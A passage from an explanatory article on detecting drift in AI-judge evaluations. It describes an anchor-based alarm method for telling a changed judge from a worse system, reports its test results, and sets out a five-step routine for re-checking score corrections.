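4. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of outputs after the quality alarm, the method blames the judge. If only the quality alarm sounds, it blames the system.

The anchors and their labels never change, so the system can't affect them. As with the betting tests described earlier, the team can check the results after every output without raising the chance of a false alarm, which Li limits to 10% for each set of bets. If both the system and the judge have changed, the method attributes the problem to the judge, because a quality alarm based on a changed judge isn't reliable.

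Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, with 1,200 outputs in each run. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger judge after 300 outputs and gave slightly higher scores. The method detected the change of judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but partly because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores.

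Stricter instructions were a harder test because they lowered most scores, which could set off the quality alarm. In half of the runs, the system also got worse. When the method allowed 300 outputs for the anchors to catch up, it attributed the lower scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. When it allowed only 50, it did so in 91 of the chatbot runs. With a longer limit, though, a team must wait longer before it can confidently attribute lower scores to the system.

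The method also needs enough anchors, and the judge has to score them often enough. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, Li used only 50 anchors and had the judge score one after every 20 outputs. The method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 98 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. It is still far better than repeatedly applying an ordinary significance test to recent anchor scores, which Li describes as the industry's default. That test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

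Li's method pools all the anchors, so it is weak at detecting a change confined to one topic. It also can't detect a change in the relation between score and truth. If the stronger judge misses a new model's mistakes, the anchor scores stay the same, and the quality alarm may not go off because it relies on that judge's scores.

### A routine for re-checking

Each of the available checks detects different changes.

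| Check | Changed mix | Changed relation | Changed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs in each score band | Usually detects it | Can miss it | Usually detects it |
| Scoring fixed anchors again | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it | Detects it |
| New labels in each band | Gaps within bands stay the same | Detects it | Detects it |

A team can combine them in five steps:

1. Choose fixed anchors from every score band, and save their trusted labels, their original scores, and the grader's version, instructions and settings.
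2. Score the anchors again on a schedule and at every known update, and compare the new scores with the old ones in each band. If the grader has changed, refit the correction to the new scores. The anchors' existing labels are still valid because the outputs haven't changed.
3. Compare the current band shares with the old ones. If the relation and the grader are the same, keep the correction for each band and recalculate the averages with the new shares.
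4. Get trusted labels for a random sample of new outputs in every band, including the lowest, and measure the mean gap that remains after correction.
5. Withdraw the correction in any band where the remaining gap is clearly larger than a limit set in advance.

Suppose a team sets the limit for the high band at 15 minutes in either direction. With 60 new labels in that band, the 95% interval extends about 10 minutes on each side of the measured gap. If the measured gap is 3 minutes, the interval runs from −7 to 13 and the team keeps the correction. If the gap is 30 minutes, the interval runs from 20 to 40 and the team withdraws the correction. If the gap is 12 minutes, the interval runs from 2 to 22, which includes values on both sides of the limit, so the team needs more labels before it can decide.

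After withdrawing a correction, the team can still estimate the overall average by applying PPI to labels for a random sample of new outputs. It shouldn't publish corrected scores for individual outputs in that band until it has refitted the correction and tested it on held-out labels.

Frequent checks can cause needless refits. If a team tested three bands every week for a year at the usual 5% level, it would expect about eight false alarms even if nothing changed. The 15-minute limit prevents most of these, because a gap has to be large as well as statistically reliable. A team that wants to check after every new label can use a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary interval.
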